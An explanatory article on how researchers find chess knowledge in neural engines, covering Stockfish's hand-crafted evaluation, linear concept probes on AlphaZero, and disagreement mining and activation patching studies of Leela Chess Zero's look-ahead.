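# Supervised concept probes and disagreement mining: two ways to find out what a chess engine knows

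## How chess engines store knowledge, and two ways to look for it

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move, usually with a number for how well each side stands. The best engines have long been stronger than any person. For decades programmers wrote the chess knowledge into engines by hand, and anyone who could read the code could look it up. The strongest engines now acquire most of that knowledge by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, none of which are labeled. To recover the knowledge, researchers can train a second, much simpler model (a probe) to detect inside the network a concept that players already have, such as material or king safety. They can also collect the positions on which the engine and some other evaluator differ, and work out what those positions have in common.

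### Search and evaluation

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) traces the basic design of a chess program to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 divided choosing a move into two tasks. Search looks ahead through possible continuations, and evaluation assigns a number to a position without looking any further.

In its simplest form, search goes through every move for one side, every reply to each, every answer to those, and so on to a fixed depth. The engine evaluates the positions where it stops. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its own best move, and plays the move that does best against the best reply. This simple search does not get far, according to the FAQ for Stockfish, a free engine that has led most rating lists. White has 20 possible first moves and a middlegame position usually offers more, so even a program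 that evaluates millions of positions per second only reaches a depth of eight or ten half-moves. Real engines therefore discard most branches early and follow a few much further.

No search of this kind reaches the end of the game from an ordinary middlegame, so the engine depends on its evaluation. Shannon doubted that anyone would ever find a simple, exact evaluation formula. In passages from his 1950 paper reproduced on a university course page, *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026), he argues that an approximate evaluation can still be built from piece counts, pawn formation, mobility and similar features, although every chess principle has exceptions.

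### A sum of named concepts

A hand-crafted evaluation follows Shannon's suggestion directly. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, set out the one that Stockfish used before it adopted a neural network. It has 13 terms: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space, and a correction called "winnable" for endgames that are hard to win. Each term is a function *c* of the position *s*, and the evaluation adds them up with equal weight:

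E(s) = c₁(s) + c₂(s) + … + c₁₃(s)

The engine calculates a middlegame and an endgame version of the score and blends the two according to how much material remains. Debian's copy of the Stockfish 12 source code includes a routine that prints the whole sum as a table, with a row for each term and columns for White, Black and the total. A user can read down the rows to see why the engine scores White as better.

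In one invented position, White has a queen, a rook, a bishop and five pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks and five pawns. Black's king has lost its pawn cover, and White's queen and bishop both attack squares next to it.

Material is the easier of the two concepts to compute. With the conventional weights of 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, White has 22 points and Black 24, so the material difference is −2 from White's side. In Stockfish's own material term, piece values change between middlegame and endgame, and piece-square tables adjust each piece's value according to its square. Two positions with identical pieces can therefore have different "material" in Stockfish's sense.

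King safety takes far more work to calculate. Stockfish 12 begins with a score for the pawns that shelter the king and the enemy pawns that advance on it. It then calculates a separate quantity, king danger. The code counts the enemy pieces that attack the squares around the king and multiplies that count by the sum of their weights (81 for a knight, 52 for a bishop, 44 for a rook, 10 for a queen). It adds 185 for each weak square near the king, and a large amount for any check the enemy can safely give next move, such as 1,084 for a rook check. It subtracts 873 if the enemy has no queen. If the total *D* exceeds 100, the middlegame score for king safety falls by *D*²/4096 and the endgame score by *D*/16. Smaller penalties follow, for example when there are no pawns on the king's side of the board.

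Because *D* is squared, the penalty grows quickly as an attack gets stronger. In the invented position, the queen and bishop contribute 2 × (10 + 52) = 124 to *D*. With every other ingredient left out, this lowers Black's score by less than 4 of the engine's internal units. If White brings the rook into the attack and can also give a safe check with it, the attackers contribute 3 × (10 + 52 + 44) = 318 and the check another 1,084. *D* is then 1,402 and the penalty is about 480 units, which can outweigh a good deal of material.

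So the sum is readable, but each name in it refers to a specific formula. For instance, Stockfish's king danger includes the difference in mobility between the two sides, even though mobility also has its own term. A chess teacher means something looser by "king safety", and the same difference in meaning affects any experiment that uses Stockfish's terms as its list of human concepts.

### Knowledge learned by self-play

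AlphaZero, which the laboratory DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, has no such list of terms. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe it as a neural network combined with a search procedure. The network takes the current position and the seven before it, and computes a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game.

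The search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which examines continuations selectively. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves, favoring moves that the policy gives a high probability or that turned out well in earlier simulations. When the line reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the record of every move that led there. In the training runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. It chose its opening moves with some randomness to keep the games varied, and after that it played the move that the simulations had visited most often.

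Training starts from random parameters and uses no human games. AlphaZero plays against itself, and an optimiser adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the moves the search favoured and its value closer to the games' outcomes. Search corrects some of the raw network's mistakes, so the network is always trained on play slightly better than it could produce alone. In this experiment, the updated network took over self-play every 1,000 training steps, and the run lasted a million steps.

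The trained network has 20 main layers. For each position, every layer computes 16,384 numbers, called activations, with 256 for each square of the board. Any information the network computes about the position on the way to its two outputs must be somewhere in these activations. But they aren't labeled with concepts such as "king safety", and the network has no table of such concepts to print.

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is AlphaZero's open-source counterpart. Volunteers built it to the same design, and because anyone can download its networks, researchers outside DeepMind can examine how they work inside. Stockfish now also evaluates positions with a learned network, the small and fast NNUE, but it has kept its own style of search.

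### Scales: centipawns, expected scores and Elo

Two engines can rank every position in the same order and still give different scores, so anyone comparing engines first has to account for their units. The traditional unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth one pawn. The unit lost that meaning as learned evaluations moved away from counting pieces, and the Stockfish developers redefined a one-pawn advantage as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. AlphaZero's value is an expected score, which notes from the University at Buffalo define as the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Leela also works with winning chances and converts them to centipawns for display in engine tournaments, according to Chess for All Ages' *Winning Percentage to Centipawns* (2019).

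The usual bridge between the two scales is an S-shaped logistic curve, but there is no single agreed curve. A forum post on the playing site Lichess, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the site's formula:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

For an advantage of 100 centipawns, this gives about 59%. On Stockfish's newer scale, the same figure means a win in half the games and a draw in nearly all the others, for an expected score of about 75%. The Buffalo notes add that a program can rescale its evaluations in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. Two engines may therefore give different numbers while judging a position the same way, so it is safer to compare the moves they prefer.

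Elo ratings apply to players, human or machine, not positions. If two players' ratings differ by *d*, the stronger player's expected share of the points in a match is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to a difference of only about 60 Elo points. Ratings from separate pools of opponents are hard to compare, and Stockfish's developers consider its rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure because no person could score enough points against it.

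### The two methods on one position

Take the invented position again, with White two points down in material and attacking the king.

To train a concept probe, a researcher first defines the concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. For plain material, the invented position's number is −2. The researcher then runs a large collection of positions through the network, records one layer's activations for each, and fits a simple model, typically a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the concept's value. The researcher tests the probe on positions that were not used in the fitting. It might return −1.8 for the invented position. One close prediction means little, but if the predictions are close over thousands of unseen positions, then material can be read from that layer. A probe for king safety would need its own rule and its own fitting, and might succeed at a different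 layer or at none. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the concept to choose its moves, and McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that they measure correlation, not cause.

Disagreement mining compares the outputs of the engine under study with those of a reference evaluator, which is a second evaluator or player. Say that a hand-crafted evaluation puts the invented position at −150 centipawns for White, while a network gives White an expected score of 0.70. On the Lichess curve, −150 centipawns is an expected score of about 0.37, so the two evaluations differ by 0.33. Either evaluator could be wrong about this one position, so the researcher repeats the comparison over a large collection, keeps the positions with the widest gaps, and looks for what they share. If most of them have an exposed king and a defender with extra material, the researcher can test whether the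 network gives more weight to such attacks than the programmers' formula does.

Disagreement mining can start without a chosen concept, which a probe requires, but it produces only a set of positions. Someone still has to find the pattern in them and check that it holds in other positions. The choice of reference evaluator also limits what the method can find, because knowledge that the engine and the evaluator share and weigh alike produces no disagreement.

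"Disagreement mining" is a name for a family of practices, and the papers themselves seldom use it. Pálsson and Björnsson write of contrasting two evaluations, and McGrath and colleagues of a "difference of opinion". Four comparisons belong to the family:

| Under study | Reference | What a shared pattern may point to |
|---|---|---|
| A neural network's evaluation | A hand-crafted evaluation | Knowledge that the programmers' terms leave out or weigh differently |
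| A newer version of an engine | An older version of it | What further training or development changed |
| An engine | A human-compatible model | Moves and ideas that people of a given strength tend to miss |
| A network's activations, read through a probe | The true value of the probed concept | Places where the network's representation departs from the concept |

A human-compatible model, such as the network Maia, learns to predict the moves that people of a given rating play. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that developers of such models may aim for similarity to human decisions instead of maximum strength. Differences between Maia and a strong engine are therefore expected, and it is their pattern that is interesting.

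The comparison in the last row combines the two methods. Each position has a true concept value, which the rule computes from the board, and a predicted one, which the probe computes from the activations. The difference between them is the position's residual. McGrath and colleagues sorted the positions by residual and looked at the worst ones, reasoning that random failures should have nothing in common. Most researchers would instead treat residuals as the probe's failures and report only their average size.

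## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

AlphaZero's self-play training did not require its network to compute the concepts people use in chess. McGrath and colleagues investigated whether it computes them anyway, at which layer, and from what point in training. They released a preprint in 2021 and a revised version in PNAS in 2022. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007. They studied the network without the tree search, so their results concern what AlphaZero computes from a position before it examines any continuation.

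### Writing the concepts down

To probe for a concept, researchers must define it as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. McGrath and colleagues give the bishop pair as a simple example. Its function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as an engine's full evaluation.

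Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version with a hand-crafted evaluation. The researchers used its total score and its separate terms, such as material, mobility and king safety. Another term, imbalance, corrects for combinations of pieces that are worth more or less together than apart. The researchers chose Stockfish 8 so that they could refer to observations in *Game Changer* (2019), a book in which Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already contrasted it with AlphaZero.

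They also programmed 116 concepts of their own. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the side to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, has a pawn pinned to its king, or could be checkmated in one move. In the Chess.com article *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers mentions others that cover forks, contested files and pawn structure.

### The positions

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from ChessBase's archive. They computed each concept's value and AlphaZero's activations for every position, then removed duplicate positions. The same opening positions recur in thousands of games, so without this step a probe could be tested on positions it was trained on.

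For concepts with a continuous value, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to choose the settings and 30,000 for the final test. For yes-or-no concepts, they took equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For example, a player is in check in only a small share of positions, so a probe that always returned "no" would otherwise look very accurate. Balancing left fewer examples for rare concepts, but every concept still had at least 50,363 training examples.

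The researchers sampled positions rather than whole games, so two positions from the same game can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Positions a move or two apart are nearly identical, so this could inflate the probes' test scores. The effect is probably small because 160,000 positions from 100,000 games is fewer than two per game on average.

### The probe and its score

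At each of the network's 20 layers, a position produces 16,384 activations. For a continuous concept, the probe is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For a yes-or-no concept, the researchers pass the same sum through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. In both cases they look for the weights that minimize

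average of (g(z) − c)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where *c* is the concept's true value. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed, so the training changes only the probe.

The squared term penalizes wrong predictions. The term with λ, known as an L1 penalty, penalizes large weights and discourages the probe from using many activations at once. With 16,384 weights fitted to 100,000 positions, an unrestricted probe could learn many accidental correlations that would not hold in new positions. Under the L1 penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the prediction error faster than it increases the penalty. Many weights therefore stay at zero, which makes the probe sparse. The researchers chose λ by cross-validation, comparing several values on positions held back from the fitting.

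For continuous concepts, they report the r² score on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the concept's mean. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always returns the mean scores 0. A score of 0.75 still leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. Because the formula uses squared errors, the typical error is then √0.25, or half, of the concept's standard deviation. If the material difference in a set of positions had a standard deviation of two pawns, a probe with an r² of 0.75 would typically be wrong by about one pawn.

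For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that guessing (50%) scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

Each probe covers one concept at one layer of one version of the network. To follow a concept through training, the researchers took networks from successive training steps and trained a new probe at every layer of each. They plotted the scores against training step and layer. They call this a "what–when–where plot" because it shows what concept a probe can detect, when in training it becomes detectable, and where in the network.

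### Why the raw input matters

A high score at some layer does not by itself show that the network has done any work. Everything needed to calculate a concept is already on the board, and the board is the network's input. The network calculates a layer's activations from that input and nothing else, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the input does. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality:

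I(c; z_d) ≤ I(c; z₀)

Here, *I* measures how much information one quantity contains about another, z₀ is the input, and z_d is the set of activations at layer *d*. A probe with unlimited computing power would score perfectly on the raw input, because it could calculate the concept function itself.

A linear probe on the raw input cannot detect whether a rook attacks a queen. Suppose White has a rook on a1 or b1, Black has a queen on a8 or b8, and no piece stands between them. The rook attacks the queen only when both are on the same file. The probe computes a weighted sum in which each piece on each square has a fixed weight, wherever the other pieces are. The sums for the two arrangements with an attack (a1 with a8, and b1 with b8) add up to the same total as the sums for the two without (a1 with b8, and b1 with a8), because each total includes the weights of both rook squares and both queen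 squares. The weighted sum therefore cannot be higher for both attacks than for both non-attacks, so the probe cannot classify all four arrangements correctly.

The task becomes easy if an early layer computes an activation that equals 1 whenever a rook and an enemy queen share an open file. A linear probe on that layer needs only this one number. The layer puts information already in the board position into a form that a weighted sum can use.

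McGrath and colleagues include the raw input in every plot as layer 0. If a probe already reads the concept well there, a good score at layer 10 is weak evidence of what the network has learned. If the score is low at layer 0 and high at layer 10, the layers in between have made the concept easier to read. The researchers relate this to predictive V-information, which measures how much information is available to an observer with limited computing ability. For an observer who can use only linear functions, it is proportional to the r² of the best linear probe.

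Another baseline is AlphaZero's network before training, when its parameters are random, which the plots show at training step 0. Even a random network combines its inputs in complicated ways and spreads them over a larger set of numbers, which may be enough to make some concepts readable by luck. An increase over step 0 must come from training.

The researchers also trained probes on random labels, and these scored zero everywhere. This is mainly a check on the procedure, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new positions. A positive score would have pointed to a leak between training and test data or some other mistake. The researchers also repeated the plots for a second AlphaZero network, trained from a different random start, to see whether the results depended on a single run.

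### Which concepts the probes could read, and where

The probe predicted Stockfish 8's total score fairly well from AlphaZero's activations. McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 after ten layers in networks trained for at least 64,000 steps. The probe's typical error is therefore up to half the standard deviation of Stockfish's scores, and the largest errors follow a pattern of their own. This is still a close match for two evaluations with such different origins.

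McGrath and colleagues report that many other concepts share a pattern. Their scores stay low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, roughly 3% of the way through the run. After that, scores rise steeply across the first layers and level off, typically beyond layer 10. The researchers conclude that the network computes these concepts in relatively early layers, and that later layers either select moves or compute features not covered by their list of concepts.

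The design of the network makes such a plateau likely. Each layer adds its own output to the activations it receives:

z_(d+1) = z_d + f(z_d)

A concept readable at layer 10 therefore tends to stay readable at layer 15 unless the later additions obscure it. The plateau does not mean the later layers keep recalculating king safety or mobility.

The pattern is different for mate threats, positions in which the opponent could checkmate the side to move in one move. The probe's accuracy on this concept keeps rising through the whole network. Detecting a mate threat requires considering each move the opponent might make and checking whether the king could escape. McGrath and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the network represents some direct consequences of the opponent's possible moves, even without search. This look-ahead is only one move deep, and the probe shows only that its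 outcome can be read from the network, not how the network computes it.

McGrath and colleagues report low probe scores for Stockfish's threats term and for some of the pawn concepts. The score for the threats term first rises during training, then falls as AlphaZero becomes stronger. Mate threats can be read from the same network, so this result does not show that AlphaZero ignores threats. Stockfish's term is a particular sum of bonuses for particular kinds of attack. A network could represent all of those attacks but weigh them so differently that a sparse linear probe fails to reproduce the sum.

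Stockfish's scores for material and imbalance can both be predicted from AlphaZero's early layers. This is unsurprising for material, because a count of pieces is already close to a weighted sum of the input. During training, AlphaZero's representation first approaches Stockfish's version of material, but after about 100,000 steps the material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers. Imbalance cannot be predicted at all from the last layer before the policy and value outputs. Doggers connects this to Sadler and Regan's observation that AlphaZero seems to judge material imbalances differently from Stockfish 8.

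That reading is plausible, but the fall in r² alone cannot establish it, because several different changes would produce the same fall. Later layers might replace Stockfish-like material with a better estimate that accounts for what the pieces can do. Or they might keep the piece count in a form that a linear probe cannot use, or drop it once earlier layers have used it.

The later layers remain mostly unexplained. The researchers made a first attempt to study them without a list of concepts by using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as combinations of a smaller number of components, with no negative values allowed. They could then display the components on the board and try to interpret them. ChessBase's 2021 article on the study describes some components that seem to show the opponent's threats or good candidate moves. Most components in the later layers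 have no known interpretation.

### The result for king safety

King safety is a harder test than material because it depends on relations between many pieces. Stockfish 8's version, as McGrath and colleagues list it, uses much the same inputs as the Stockfish 12 formula: attackers near the king and the pawns that shelter it. A probe cannot calculate most of this by adding up a value for each piece's position, for the same reason it cannot detect the rook's attack on the queen.

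McGrath and colleagues report that the r² for king safety rises sharply at around 32,000 training steps, as do the scores for several other complex concepts. They plot the detailed result in the supplementary material but give no r² value for it in the text. The finding shows that information matching Stockfish's king-safety formula becomes much easier to read at a particular stage of training, but it doesn't justify saying that AlphaZero "has" the concept to any stated degree of accuracy.

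Kramnik's assessment points to a similar period. Before seeing the other results, he compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero and judged that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His view is separate evidence because he was judging how well the versions handled attacks in games, not how closely they matched Stockfish's formula. It cannot show that the readable information caused the better play, since the 64,000-step version also seemed to him somewhat stronger in every respect.

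### Predicting AlphaZero's value from named concepts

Since a successful probe does not show that the network uses the concept, McGrath and colleagues also ran an experiment in the opposite direction. Instead of predicting a concept from the activations, they predicted AlphaZero's value from a handful of concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

This is a surrogate model, a simple, readable model that imitates the output of a complicated one. AlphaZero's value runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The tanh function squeezes any number into that range and is also the last step in AlphaZero's own calculation of the value. The researchers chose the weights that minimized the average absolute difference between the surrogate's output v̂ and the network's value over 100,000 positions. They refitted the model at successive stages of training to see how the weights changed.

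The researchers started with piece counts alone. The five inputs were the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens between the side to move and its opponent, and positions in which all five were zero were left out. Dividing each weight by the weight of a pawn gives an estimate of each piece's worth, as implied by AlphaZero's value. By 128,000 training steps, these estimates had moved close to the conventional piece values, which AlphaZero was never given during training.

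In the invented position from earlier, White attacks Black's king with a bishop and a rook against two rooks. The queens and pawns cancel out, leaving White a bishop up and a rook down. If a pawn had a weight of 0.2, a bishop would have 0.6 and a rook 1.0, so with White to move and no constant term the model would predict tanh(0.6 − 1.0), or about −0.38, a clear advantage for Black. Because the model has no input that could represent the attack, its prediction would be the same if Black's king were perfectly safe.

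The researchers next fitted a model with six Stockfish terms. The terms have different scales, so they first divided each by its standard deviation. A weight then shows how much the prediction shifts, before the tanh, when a term changes by one ordinary step. None of the weights was distinguishable from zero in the untrained network. They emerged in this order:

| Stockfish term | When its weight first differs clearly from zero | What happens afterwards |
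|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,000 steps | Grows quickly, levels off, then declines |
| Space | 2,000 steps | Remains one of several contributors |
| King safety, mobility, threats | After 8,000 steps | Increase substantially from 32,000 steps |
| Imbalance | 32,000 steps | Soon returns to about zero |

Material dominates early in training. Later, as Doggers describes the curves, material loses some importance while mobility and king safety gain. People learn in a similar order, counting pieces before they learn to judge an attack. The weights for king safety, mobility and threats grow at about the same time as their probe scores rise sharply, so this information becomes easier to read inside the network as it becomes more closely related to the network's output.

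The two experiments also agree about imbalance. Its weight in the surrogate model is close to zero, and probes cannot read it from the final layer. McGrath and colleagues note that this would be expected if AlphaZero's evaluation does not use imbalance directly. Either experiment alone would be weak evidence for that conclusion, since a probe may miss a concept that the network uses, and a regression may give a small weight to a concept whose effect other terms already cover.

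The second problem affects the other weights too. A side with extra material usually has more mobility, and a side with more space often does too. When terms overlap like this, several different sets of weights can fit the data almost equally well. Part of the decline in material's weight may therefore be a shift of weight to mobility, even if a rook counts for no less in AlphaZero's evaluation. The weights describe the surrogate model, whose only information about a position is its six inputs.

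### Sparsity, subjective concepts and the missing threshold

McGrath and colleagues discuss several limits of their probing method, starting with its sparse probes. An L1 penalty works best when a small number of activations carry a concept. If the network spreads the concept thinly over thousands of activations, the penalty pushes the probe to discard many of them, and the score understates how much information the activations contain. The nonzero weights also don't reliably identify the activations that matter. When two activations carry nearly the same information, the penalty may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

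Some of the concepts are subjective. Whether White is in check has one correct answer, but two grandmasters can disagree about how safe a king is. The experiment treats Stockfish's number as the correct answer, but Stockfish's programmers tuned the formula to win games in combination with the engine's search, and they changed it between versions. A low probe score for king safety could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute king safety, or that it computes a better version than Stockfish's. A high score would show only agreement with Stockfish's formula.

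There is also no value of r² above which a concept counts as "represented", because the score depends partly on the test positions. Suppose a probe for material makes errors with a variance of 1, measured in squared pawns. If the material differences in the test set have a variance of 4, r² is 0.75. If the positions are more evenly matched and the variance is 2, the same errors give an r² of 0.5. It is therefore risky to rank concepts by their scores and conclude that the network represents one better than another. Comparing a single concept across layers and training steps is much safer, because the positions and labels stay the same, and the study's main findings are of this kind.

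A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, might find concepts that a linear one misses. McGrath and colleagues preferred linear probes because a flexible probe could learn to calculate the concept itself, and its score would then reflect the probe's abilities rather than AlphaZero's. Researchers still disagree about this trade-off. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), compared linear and more complex probes on Stockfish's network and checked the results against playing strength. They found that a linear probe's accuracy is a "somewhat unreliable" guide to how important a concept is to the engine.

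## Probing Leela Chess Zero and other chess transformers

No published work appears to repeat the AlphaZero study on Leela at the same scope. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 alone, because they split its terms by side and by phase of the game. The closest work seems to be *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023), which uses their concept detection for publicly available chess models and names Leela among the largest projects of that kind. *Playing Dumb* (2026) defines 172 yes-or-no concepts to study a chess transformer, 40 of which follow McGrath and colleagues. Its king danger concept is far simpler than Stockfish's and is true if the opponent attacks five or more of the squares next to the king.

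Most of the probing of Leela looks for something other than material or king safety. It looks for moves that nobody has played yet.

### Predicting the third move

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, using only its policy, without tree search. Even without search, a Lichess bot that plays from the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600.

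The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than pieces of text. Each square has 768 activations at every layer, and attention heads carry information between squares. The network calculates a move's probability from the final activations on only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that information about later moves would also be stored on the squares those moves involve.

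Each player's turn counts as one move. In the main example, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. Leela receives the starting position and has to output only the knight move. The probe has to predict h4, the square where the third move lands, from Leela's activations on that same starting position. This label comes from the puzzle's solution. Unlike a material count, it can't be calculated from the board with a simple formula.

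The probe gives every square *y* a score that depends on the activations there and on the landing square of the first move, *t*₁. Leaving out a bias term, the score is

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁)

Here *h* stands for a square's activations. The learned matrices U and V each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. A softmax then turns the 64 scores into probabilities. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from. Both probes are called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations separately.

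Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of their puzzles and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy for the landing square peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random parameters, and Leela's training accounts for the difference. Random guessing among the 64 squares would be right less than 2% of the time. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy in predicting the move, but the plotted result covers only the landing square. The researchers also give the probe the square where the first move lands, which makes the prediction easier.

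### Interfering with the network

Leela might not use a future move in its choice even if a probe can read that move from its activations, so Jenner and colleagues intervened in the network, mainly with activation patching. They took a puzzle and made a second version with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoils the winning move. They then ran the original puzzle through Leela, but overwrote the activations on one square at one layer with those from the spoiled version. If the winning move loses probability, the overwritten activations held information that the network used to choose it.

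They measured how much patching lowered the correct move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered them by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

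Attention head 12 in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight for that link to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

They also identified 78 heads, out of 360, whose attention follows the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might compute what the rook does from its new square. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's destination square in the heads for the piece that moved. In 60% of the puzzles with a continuation beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. In the conference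 version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues report that their results also hold for Leela's value output.

This is stronger evidence than the AlphaZero probes provide, because it concerns what the network uses and not only what a researcher can read from it. The two can differ within the same network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes could recover information about the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, yet patching the squares where those replies land had no significant direct effect. Leela may not use that information, or it may use it indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time misses.

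### Disagreement chose the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not test Leela on ordinary positions. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and a second, much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has only 390,000 parameters. They applied three filters:

- They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the moves the solver has to find.
- They dropped it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves.
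- They dropped it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that the remaining lines were close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles survived, or 2.5% of the total.

The first two filters together are disagreement mining, with the weak network as the reference evaluator. They keep the positions that Leela gets right and the weak network gets wrong. Jenner and colleagues used this disagreement to pick data for a supervised probe, rather than to catalog what the positions share, which is the method's usual purpose. They reasoned that a position the weak network can solve might not need look-ahead.

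They used the weak network again to choose the spoiled positions for patching. Each change had to push Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network's output. This rules out crude changes that any player would notice, such as adding an enemy pawn that attacks the landing square. The patching experiments therefore target what Leela computes and the weak network does not.

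The puzzle selection also limits how widely the result applies. In 83% of the surviving puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because White or Black has sacrificed a piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection. In the remaining 17%, the effects are generally weaker, and the special attention weight in layer 12 matters less than the head's other weights combined. The filters also help the probe directly, because a third move is only predictable if the reply is forced and Leela can find the continuation. The 92% figure therefore describes hard, forcing tactics that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues state that they are not claiming Leela looks ahead in every position.

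### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves of a line. The probe's accuracy falls for moves further ahead and is low for the seventh, but still higher than for a random network. Results were also quite different for different kinds of puzzle. For instance, the head in layer 12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate than in others.

Jenner and colleagues had left open whether Leela compares several lines. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of around one half. Patching the landing square of one first move raised the probability of the other. Patching the third move of one line often also raised the probability of the other line's first move. This second effect would be unexpected in a network that evaluated each first move without looking ahead.

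It is still unclear whether Leela runs something like a small search or has learned a very large number of patterns that span several moves ("a sacrifice here, a rook check there"). In either case, the activations would encode future moves, and those activations would affect the output. Cruz concedes that his experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

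Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They fed the activations from each layer straight into the policy output, skipping the later layers, and read off the move the network would play at that depth. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues.

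This is disagreement mining inside a single network, with an earlier layer as the reference evaluator, and the positions share a pattern. The correct move is a check in 77% of them and the line involves a sacrifice in 87%, but in 68% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Look-ahead still seems to work in these positions. The bilinear probe predicts the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and the patching results are similar to the earlier ones.

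To find out what changes between the layers, Sandmann and colleagues turned to Stockfish 8's terms, including king safety. They did not train probes for them. For a concept *c* and a layer's move probabilities π, they calculated

preference = Σ π(m) × (c(after m) − c(before m))

This measure is the average change in the concept if the layer chose the move. In the early and middle layers, the likely moves tend to create threats and expose the enemy king. In the late layers, they do more to protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The measure describes the moves, so it cannot show that Leela represents king safety internally.

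Sandmann and colleagues then shifted the activations at layer 13 in the direction that makes the policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The model solved 92.4% of a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, and the same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. But the intervention does more than restore forgotten answers, because it also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices unusually often, so a push toward aggressive play should help with many of them.

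Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar failure in a newer Leela network, BT4. White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the policy gives that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the error to too much weight on defensive duties connected with White's g2 pawn, though this is a single position. Their method, a relative of sparse autoencoders, splits activations into features without labels, and they then check the features against chess rules. One feature marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture, with 97% precision and 87% recall. Another seems to mark mate threats by the enemy queen, with 67% precision but only 10% recall.

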